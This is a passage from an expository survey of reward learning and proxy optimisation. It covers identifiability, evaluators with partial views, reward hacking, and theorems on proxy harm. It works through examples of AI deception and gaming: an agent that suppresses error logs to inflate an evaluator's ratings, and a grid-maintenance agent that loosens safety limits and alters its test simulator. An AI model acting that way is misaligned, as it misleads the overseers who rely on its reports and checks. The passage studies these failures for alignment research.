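*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test. The data are sufficient for a purpose, such as finding the best policy, if any two reward functions that would produce the same unlimited data also lead to the same result. This is the earlier condition for a recoverable target, with reward functions as the possible worlds.

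Many ambiguities pass the test. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 10 for each parcel it delivers. Another reward function gives 4 for picking up a parcel and 6 for delivering it, and subtracts the 4 if the robot drops the parcel or ends its run still holding it. The two functions reward individual steps differently but give every complete run the same total, or *return*. Comparing complete runs therefore cannot distinguish them, but the choice of policy does not depend on which is right.

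The general version is called *potential shaping*. It gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of runs determine the reward function except for this kind of shaping and the rewards for steps that can never occur. Neither affects the best policy in the environment where people made the comparisons. The rewards for impossible steps could matter if the robot were moved to a building where those steps were possible.

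Other ambiguities do change decisions. Suppose a viewer always picks the film she likes better, and ranks a comedy above a thriller above a documentary. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit her choices, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. Now suppose a service must either show the thriller or toss a coin between the other two. The coin toss is worth 5 on average under both sets of rewards, so the thriller is the better choice under the first set and the worse one under the second.

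Occasional mistakes would help here, because a viewer whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model picks the film with the lower reward more often when the two rewards are close. Her error rates therefore show how far apart the rewards are. For the same reason, a person who demonstrates a task reveals more about its reward if she makes mistakes, but makes them less often the more reward they lose, than if she acts perfectly. Both inferences depend on having the right model of the mistakes and assume that people know what they are judging.

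### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball rated it highly.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator in this position. She sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. She then follows the Bradley-Terry model, but compares the returns that she expects given her beliefs:

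$$P(o \text{ preferred to } o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o']\big)\Big)$$

G is the true return of a run, and a larger β means the human evaluator makes fewer mistakes. Standard RLHF doesn't account for her limited view of the run. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF learns how good a run looks to her and favours the policy whose runs look best on average.

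In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver, with normal logging, or try it with a command that suppresses error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. The driver is worth 1 point, and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the error.

Suppose the log mentions the driver and nothing else. Either the agent stopped, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −5. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, she values the log at −2. A logged failure has a return of −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her estimate of the return by 2, although it lowers the actual return by 1.

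The table gives the average returns in two settings. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50% when the log shows nothing about the installation. In the other, it installs successfully 10% of the time, and she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| After installing the driver | True return (50%, 50%) | Apparent return (50%, 50%) | True return (10%, 90%) | Apparent return (10%, 90%) |
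|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% setting, normal logging is best, but hiding errors looks best to the evaluator. In the 10% setting, the agent should stop, but the evaluator is so suspicious of silence that an attempt that will probably fail looks better. Lang and colleagues obtained both failures when they trained reward models on simulated evaluators.

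They define these failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy increases both the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates returns and the average apparent return. When the agent hides errors, the overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy reduces the average amount by which she underestimates returns, but also reduces the true return. In the 10% setting, attempting the installation removes an underestimate of 5.4 at a cost of 3.5.

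Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal policy that looks worse. The apparent return equals the true return plus the overestimation minus the underestimation, so a policy that looks better than another but is really worse must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

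More suspicion would stop the agent from hiding errors in the 50% setting, but only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. She would be certain of this if she knew that the agent always hid its errors. But evaluators rarely know an agent's policy that well, and in the 10% setting suspicion is the problem.

### When knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough

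Part of the trouble is that standard RLHF uses the wrong signal model, as the film service did when it counted every click as approval. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a learner could recover if it knew exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation.

Let B be the matrix of her beliefs, so that BG lists the return she expects for each observation. Let Γ be the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the returns of whole runs. Another return function G̃ then fits all possible feedback exactly when

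$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

where c is a constant. The change G′ has to meet two conditions. It must average to zero under her beliefs for every observation (it lies in the kernel of B), and it must be possible to produce it from rewards for individual states (it lies in the image of Γ). If only G′ = 0 meets both, unlimited feedback fixes the return function up to a constant. Otherwise no algorithm can identify the right one without further assumptions.

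The CUDA example remains ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtracting 100 from the reward for success with normal logging leaves all her judgements the same. But the best policy under the new rewards is to suppress errors. In the 50% setting, a simulated learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs still ended up suppressing errors. It found the right policy in the 10% setting, which the researchers attributed to luck.

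In a similar example with the Python package NumPy, the learner can resolve the ambiguity. A silent log can mean that the agent installed NumPy successfully or that it stopped beforehand. The return from stopping is a sum of rewards for states that also appear in unambiguous logs, so the learner can calculate it. It can then infer the value of a silent success from the evaluator's opinion of the silent log. The learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in both settings tested, while standard RLHF failed in both.

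The learner doesn't need to know the human's beliefs perfectly. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in B lead to only small errors in the inferred returns. But the bound on those errors depends on the inverse of a matrix built from B, so it becomes very loose when two return functions are almost indistinguishable. The correction for an LLM judge has the same weakness when the judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

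### Modelling beliefs with features

Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible run of a complex system. Lang and Forré assume instead that she thinks in terms of a limited number of features. Each run ξ has a list of true feature strengths λ(ξ), and each observation o has a list of strengths ε(o) that she believes are present. With R as the weights she gives the features, the true return and her rating are

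$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \langle \varepsilon(o), R\rangle$$

The learner must know which features the human rater cares about, how strongly each is present in every run, and how strongly she believes each is present in everything she sees. It then has to infer only the weight she gives each feature. It may already know some restrictions on these weights, such as that two of them have opposite signs. If every run's true feature list is a linear combination of the lists she believes, the same combination of her ratings gives the true return.

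In one of their examples, an evaluator rates code snippets that may be valid and may have security holes. Suppose she values validity at 1 and a security hole at −3. She misses the hole in one valid snippet and rates the snippet 1. If she never notices a hole in any snippet, her ratings would be the same whatever she thought of holes, so a reward function that gives holes a positive value would fit her ratings perfectly. If she does notice the hole in another valid snippet, she rates that one −2, and the difference between the two ratings shows that she values a hole at −3. A learner with the information that she missed the first hole can then correct that snippet's value from 1 to −2.

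The learner can use a model that *covers* the true model, without knowing the evaluator's exact features. A model covers the true one if, for any weights the evaluator might have, it has weights that give the same return for every run and the same rating for every observation. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, any weights that fit her ratings give the true return, because the model can express the true return and only one return is consistent with the ratings.

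A very general model covers more possible evaluators but may leave more ambiguity about the return. In another of their examples, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid that contains a button, and the evaluator watches from one side. All that matters to her about their positions is whether the hand and the button are in the same square, adjacent squares or opposite corners. A model that distinguishes all 16 arrangements covers hers, and it recovers the return if it requires arrangements she considers equivalent to have equal rewards. Without that requirement, it still covers hers but doesn't recover the return, because from the side she can't tell an arrangement from its mirror image.

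If the learner's model of the evaluator doesn't cover the true one, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the model may still fit the ratings perfectly. Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that the code evaluator notices every hole. With the original four snippets, exactly one set of weights fits her ratings, and those weights give holes no penalty. Adding the snippet whose hole she noticed would reveal a problem, because the learner would expect equal ratings for two snippets that she rated 1 and −2. But the least-squares fit would still put the penalty for a hole at 1.5 instead of 3.

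Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal features of a large AI model, and hope that a linear map can translate those features into the evaluator's own features and beliefs. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret, offer some support for this. The proposal is still theoretical, and finding a linear translation for what a feature means doesn't guarantee one for what a particular person mistakenly believes.

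### One reward for people who disagree

These models have a single evaluator with fixed values, whereas most reward models pool the choices of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be who the annotator is, what instructions she received or what day it is.

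They describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and two possible answers have the following benefits.

| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average benefit | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
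| General advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Pell Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |

A reward model without income as an input scores general advice higher than the grant information by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The chatbot then gives everyone general advice, for an average benefit of 0.8. Giving everyone the grant information would raise the average to 2.0, and giving each group the answer it needs would raise it to 2.8.

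The comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, which accounts for 1.2 of the lost 2.0. The remaining 0.8 comes from the hypothesis class, because a function of the question and answer alone has to rank the answers the same way for both groups. Ratings could fix the first loss if people used the scale the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a least-squares fit to each person's utilities converges on the average. Only information about the user, which the chatbot might get by asking, can fix the second loss. With that information, ordinary comparisons are enough to reach 2.8.

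The pooled comparisons don't show that there are two groups. If all users had the same tastes and a reward difference of 1.39, general advice would also win 80% of the time. Asking each person the same question twice would help, because users with firm opposing views would repeat their answers, while users with identical tastes and independent mistakes would give the same answer twice only 68% of the time.

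With more than two answers, the reward model can also depart from majority opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes that people compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can assign any scores. Suppose the chatbot has four other possible answers. High-income users like them less than both original answers, while low-income users rank them between the grant information, which they like most, and general advice, which they like least. General advice wins 80% of comparisons against each of the other five answers. The grant information wins 20% against general advice and 100% against the other four, for an average of 84%. The grant information now ranks first, although no user's preference between the original two answers has changed.

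This gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If high-income users pretended to like the grant information least, its average would fall to 20% and general advice would come first again.

Distributional preference learning estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. On data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without information about which annotators had which instructions. Marking down answers with uncertain rewards also made the reward model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses, which users get by tricking a chatbot past its safeguards. A wide range is a useful warning of disagreement, but it can also come from ordinary noise, and it doesn't show who disagrees.

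### Letting people say they can't choose

One person can also have conflicting aims. If one driving route is faster but less safe than another, an annotator who has to choose may pick either, and a reward model can't distinguish this conflict from indifference. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) also let annotators answer "equivalent" or "incomparable", and fit a separate reward for each objective.

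In their model, the probability of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives, and the probability of "incomparable" depends on how spread out those differences are. Suppose one route is better than another by 4 for speed and worse by 4 for safety. The sum is zero, as it would be for two identical routes, so forced choices cannot distinguish the two cases. If annotators can also answer "incomparable", then with one reasonable choice of the model's parameters they would do so 98% of the time for the conflicting routes and 17% of the time for identical ones.

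The model also has drawbacks. Developers must know the number of objectives in advance. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more objectives, no model with the behaviour they want can have a loss that is convex in the reward differences, so training may settle on a poor fit.

The formula also implies a new ambiguity when there are three objectives. Some changes that mix the objectives then leave every probability the same, as swapping speed and safety does with two. For example, an option that is better than the alternative by 1 on one objective and equal on the other two produces the same answers as an option that is better by 2/3 on two objectives and worse by 1/3 on the third. The first option is at least as good as the alternative on every objective and the second isn't, so this ambiguity can change a decision.

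### Separating preferences from spurious cues

A reward model can also learn to reward length or agreement with the user for its own sake if the answers annotators prefer tend to be long or agreeable. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to find a representation that keeps the factors people care about and drops the spurious ones.

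Both versions of the method assume that hidden factors generate each question and answer. The simpler version uses a *surrogate*, a measured variable such as length that stands for the suspected bias. It treats factors that are statistically independent of the surrogate as genuine and the rest as spurious. The other version instead relies on differences between annotators and keeps the factors that all of them use. Each version comes with a proof that, under the following assumptions, unlimited data determine the genuine factors up to a reversible re-encoding.

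| Version | Assumption | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | The text preserves all the hidden factors | The learner can reconstruct them from the text |
| Surrogate | Genuine factors are independent of the surrogate | A rule for telling genuine factors from spurious ones |
| Surrogate | Any event that involves spurious factors changes in probability for some values of the surrogate | No spurious factor can pass as a genuine one |
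| Annotators | Each person's reward is a weighted sum of some factors, plus noise whose distribution reveals its parameters | Ratings determine each person's reward function |
| Annotators | Texts and people's weights vary in every direction | The learned factors contain the same information as the true ones |
| Annotators | Weights don't cancel out by coincidence | The learner can tell which factors each person uses |
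| Annotators | Everyone uses all the genuine factors | The method doesn't discard a genuine factor |
| Annotators | No spurious factor influences everyone | The method doesn't keep a shared bias |

The assumption that genuine factors are independent of the surrogate is easy to violate. If longer answers in the data are also more complete, completeness is not independent of length, and the method discards it.

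Ng and colleagues tested only the surrogate version. On synthetic data, the learned and true factors predicted each other well, with an average R² of 0.83 (1 would be perfect). They then used two text datasets with artificial biases. In one, the training data mostly attached the phrase "Yes, you are right" to correct answers. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They varied these correlations in the test data and recorded each method's lowest accuracy.

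| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 63% | 60% |
| Earlier debiasing method | 54% | 34% |
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The standard model did worse than chance when its shortcut stopped working. The new method avoided that, but its accuracy was still modest. In the agreement test, it stayed within 0.05 of a model trained without the added phrase, which suggests that the small underlying language model caused many of the remaining errors.

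Removing the spurious factors may also have contributed less to the improvement than the table suggests. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that used all the learned factors, including the spurious ones, had a lowest accuracy of 55%, so most of the rise from 31% to 60% seems to come from the new representation as a whole. Removing the spurious factors had a clearer effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

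The version without a surrogate is attractive because developers often don't know which biases to look for, but it defines a genuine factor as one that all annotators share. If every annotator likes a confident tone, the method keeps that preference as genuine, but it discards mention of the Pell Grant as spurious if only low-income students care about it.

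## When an unrecovered target leads to bad choices

A learner that can't recover its target may still choose well. Suppose a film service promotes the genre with the highest click rate to all its viewers.

| Genre | Viewers it satisfies | Click rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 70% | 40% | −30 |
| Thriller | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Documentary | 40% | 10% | −30 |

All three click rates underestimate satisfaction by 20 or 30 points. The service still promotes comedies, which is the right choice. Now suppose that documentaries satisfy 90% of viewers instead of 40%, but have such dull posters that people click on them no more than before. The service sees the same clicks, so it promotes comedies again and forgoes 20 points of satisfaction.

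Write v for an option's true value, p for its proxy value and e for the error, p − v. If b is the best option and c is the one the service chooses, the loss is

$$v_b - v_c = (e_c - e_b) - (p_c - p_b)$$

An error that affects every option equally therefore does no harm, and a large lead on the proxy can outweigh a large difference in errors. In the second case, the errors are −30 for comedies and −80 for documentaries, a difference of 50. Comedies lead by only 30 points in clicks, so choosing them loses 20 points of satisfaction. If documentaries satisfied 71% of viewers, the service would still choose wrongly, but it would lose only one point.

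The owners could check three genres by hand, but a system that can reach millions of states by trading one thing off against another may find options whose errors nobody has thought about.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Many proxies cover only some of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this worry into a model with four premises:

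1. People value several attributes of the world, and their utility rises whenever any one of them rises.
2. The proxy mentions only some of these attributes, and it rises with each one it mentions.
3. All the attributes draw on shared resources. Lowering any attribute frees resources that can raise another, until the first attribute reaches a floor.
4. The system keeps changing the world, by whatever route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

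Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could get a higher proxy score by lowering one of those attributes slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

Their example is a recommender whose designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the service starts with a score of 1 for each attribute in the proxy and 7 for each of the others. If it trades the two pairs off evenly, it passes through these states:

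| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises true utility at first. True utility falls below its starting level only in about the last 1% of the proxy's rise, so a system that stopped just short of the maximum would do no harm.

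The second theorem concerns how bad the final state can be. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or has less utility than that level. Fully optimising the proxy then pushes utility down to any chosen level or below, provided that an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum.

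The proof starts with the acceptable states, which are those with at least the named utility. Because this set is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the system can raise the proxy score further by sacrificing more of the unmentioned attribute to increase a mentioned one. The proxy's maximum therefore lies outside the acceptable states.

The condition on the floor is easy to leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't mention it in their introduction, where they write that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off.

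### Which premise does the damage

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose we value happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Compactness holds here, but it is too weak to guarantee harm. Fully optimising the proxy leaves happiness (x) at about 4.25 and beauty (y) at its floor of 0. If the world starts at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The floor on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise by only another 0.07 and utility would end at about −5.7.

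Compactness is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower limit satisfies it. One could squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states. The system would end in the same corner, and the move from (3, 3) would still make things worse, but the theorem would no longer apply.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps some unmentioned attribute above its floor. Full optimisation of the proxy then misses the best state.
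- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than when they started.

In the example's best state, each attribute is about 3.32 and the utility is 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

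These conditions are easier to apply, but Actual Balance assumes a large part of the conclusion. The first theorem already puts the unmentioned attributes at their floors, and Actual Balance adds that this is worse than the present, which may or may not be true in a given case. Neth also describes a case where all four premises hold but maximising the proxy also maximises true utility. Two attributes share a budget of 5, and the one in the proxy is worth twice as much per unit, so spending everything on it is best by both measures.

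Leaving attributes out of a proxy is therefore not enough to cause harm. They fall to their floors because of the third premise, that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made a similar point, that the assumptions that everything strictly rises with each attribute were "doing a lot of work". If viewers leave a service that shows them the same thing every day, cutting diversity also cuts revenue, so a system that maximises revenue will keep some diversity even though its proxy doesn't include it. Where attributes do compete for resources, the harm depends on how much people would miss an attribute at its floor.

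The first theorem also covers proxies that people don't value in themselves, such as clicks. Neth points out that the proof requires only the proxy, not true utility, to increase with the attributes included in the proxy. If clicks and satisfaction compete for the same places on a list, fully optimising clicks reduces satisfaction to its minimum.

### Changing the proxy in time

People can also revise a proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility that a small increase in it adds per unit of resources. At the start of the recommender example, revenue is seven times as sensitive as diversity, so trading diversity for revenue increases utility. When every attribute reaches 5, the sensitivities are equal, so the trading should stop.

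They prove that if people keep updating the proxy to cover the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the best state. The proof also requires assumptions about the shape of the utility and cost functions. Neth objects that anyone who could measure the sensitivities could measure true utility, and wouldn't need a proxy. Holding attributes fixed can also be a bad idea. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers gives the example of a growing tree, which a system would have to keep cutting to hold its height fixed.

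Neth suggests stopping optimisation when things start to get worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, although that may also be hard to tell when the effects take years to appear.

### Proxies that are safe to improve

An unmentioned attribute is only one way for a proxy to differ from its target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when any difference at all is safe. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

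$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*, and a system can raise the proxy by any route without ever lowering the true reward.

Two kinds of unhackable proxy are uninteresting. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same value, so it offers no guidance. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The main theorem is that every other proxy is hackable if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, meets this condition.

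The film service's click rates rank the three genres correctly in the original table, but they can misrank a random mixture of genres. Suppose the service promotes comedies to a random half of its viewers and documentaries to the other half. This mixture satisfies 55% of viewers and has a click rate of 25%. Promoting only thrillers satisfies 50% and has a click rate of 30%, so switching from the mixture to thrillers raises clicks but lowers satisfaction.

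The general reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state. In the space of visit counts, policies with equal reward lie on flat surfaces. Unless the proxy's surfaces are parallel to those of the true reward, some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. An open set always has room for a small step in that direction.

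The proxy can misrank policies even when they are all nearly optimal under it. Promoting comedies 90% of the time and thrillers 10% has a click rate of 39% and satisfies 68% of viewers. Promoting comedies 95% of the time and documentaries 5% has a lower click rate, 38.5%, but satisfies 68.5%. Choosing the first policy over the second would reduce the share of satisfied viewers by only half a percentage point, and a service that maximises clicks over all mixtures still promotes only comedies.

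### A finite set of policies

Some imperfect proxies are safe when the learner has fewer options. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable if the robot can't choose at random? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

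In the last row, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 on the proxy and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, but the owner values a clean kitchen at 3 and the other two rooms together at 2.5. Raising the kitchen's true value from 2 to 3 is enough to make the proxy unsafe.

Random choice makes the first row unsafe too. Cleaning the attic with 90% probability scores 0.9 on the proxy and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0, but the owner would rather have the kitchen cleaned.

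According to the original theorem for finite sets, every true reward has some non-trivial, inequivalent proxy that is unhackable if at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The simplest counterexample to the original theorem has two policies. A proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, the other way round, which makes it hackable, or equally, which makes it trivial. The same is true of any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one line, because every reward function ranks them in order along the line, in reverse order or all equally.

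Shortening the main theorem to "every imperfect proxy is hackable" makes it false, because this drops the condition on the policies. The cleaning robot is a counterexample. In their abstract, Skalse and colleagues keep the condition but leave out equivalent proxies. They write that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, but doubling every reward gives a safe proxy that isn't constant.

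The finite theorem is also easy to overinterpret, because it guarantees that a safe proxy exists but not that a developer's proxy is safe.

Calling a proxy "hackable" also does not mean that a system will go wrong, because the definition counts policies that no training process would find. A dishwashing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but designers do not need to plan for that. Skalse and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

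One way to relax the definition is to ignore small disagreements, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does for *world models*, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most one percentage point. If the agent plans over an effective horizon of 11 steps and the model rates one policy more than 1 unit of reward better than another, the other policy can't actually be more than 1 unit better. At 100 steps, both gaps can be almost 50 units. Small prediction errors therefore matter much more when an agent plans far ahead.

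### Errors that training barely notices

A hackable proxy does harm only if training moves towards the policies it overrates. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this for *policy gradient* methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjust a model in the direction that most increases its average reward. In the simplest version of their setting, the model has a score for each possible answer y and gives it a probability π(y) that grows with the score. During training, the score changes at the rate

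$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where r(y) is the answer's proxy reward and V is the model's current average. An answer gains score only if it beats the average, and its effect on training is proportional to its probability. Even a large error therefore has little influence if the model almost never gives that answer. This holds even when training uses exact averages over all possible answers, so it isn't only a matter of rare answers failing to turn up in a sample.

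Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce policies within a distance ε of each other, up to training time T, if the wrongly scored answers have a total starting probability of at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B is the length of the longest feature vector representing an answer. T is roughly the number of updates multiplied by their size. If Δ is 2 and B is 1, the bound guarantees that the policies stay within one percentage point of each other until T = 1 only if the starting probability is below about one in 2 million. At T = 2 the limit is about one in 49 billion. The bound may well be pessimistic, but it shows that the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues.

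### Errors that help

Some errors can even speed up learning. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the best answer starts with a probability of 1% and the mediocre one with 20%. The formula then gives these initial rates of change:

| Answer | Starting probability | Rate with the true reward | Rate if the proxy gives the mediocre answer −1 |
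|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| All others, combined | 79% | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's score rises about 18 times as fast as the best one's. Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, its average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer then beats the average by only 0.2 and has a tiny probability, so training nearly stops. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's score rises. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long training time if the best answer's starting probability is small enough.

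The proof assumes the answers share no features, so raising one answer's score doesn't directly affect another's. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning one can help with the other and the delay may disappear.

The same mechanism can stall training on a bad but common answer that gets a mediocre proxy reward, even though the best answer still has the highest proxy reward.

Shang and colleagues tested part of this on real language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting a response with a verb, and compared two rewards. One gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point for following both and nothing otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. When the two were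 about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, one instruction was much easier but the half points succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Whether this is a harmful or a beneficial error depends on the target. If only a fully correct response has value, giving half points is a harmful error. If a half-correct response is worth half as much as a fully correct one, the all-or-nothing reward is a beneficial error, because it misstates the response's value but still helped.

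In a larger experiment, Shang and colleagues tested which measure of a reward model's accuracy best predicts how much it improves a chatbot. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. Developers usually count how often a reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one. Their own revised measure doesn't penalize such mistakes when the worse answers score below the chatbot's average. It usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't consistently help, so errors on those answers were probably not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts improvement so poorly.

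### Agents that optimise a fixed proxy completely

Training usually stops long before the proxy reaches its maximum, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that reaches it. A designer fixes a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

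Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. The first has no information about its environment or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with untrained controls that falls over and stays there. The second knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, and it may rearrange the world in ways that almost nobody wants. They call a result *catastrophic* if its value falls below a threshold set between the values these two agents achieve.

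One example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes leave the grid open to a huge blackout. A designer could forbid any one of these tricks after noticing it, but could not list them all in advance.

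The main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the true reward r\* a proxy r̂ must contain to avoid catastrophe on average:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

V† is the threshold. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best possible reward chosen without information. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, which measures how different the coins are. The number p is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach the first few safe outcomes the designer identifies, so the designer needs a long list.

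The limit depends heavily on these numbers. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Any modern reward model is much larger. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme cases in mind, in which identifying one safe outcome takes terabytes and the list has millions or billions of entries.

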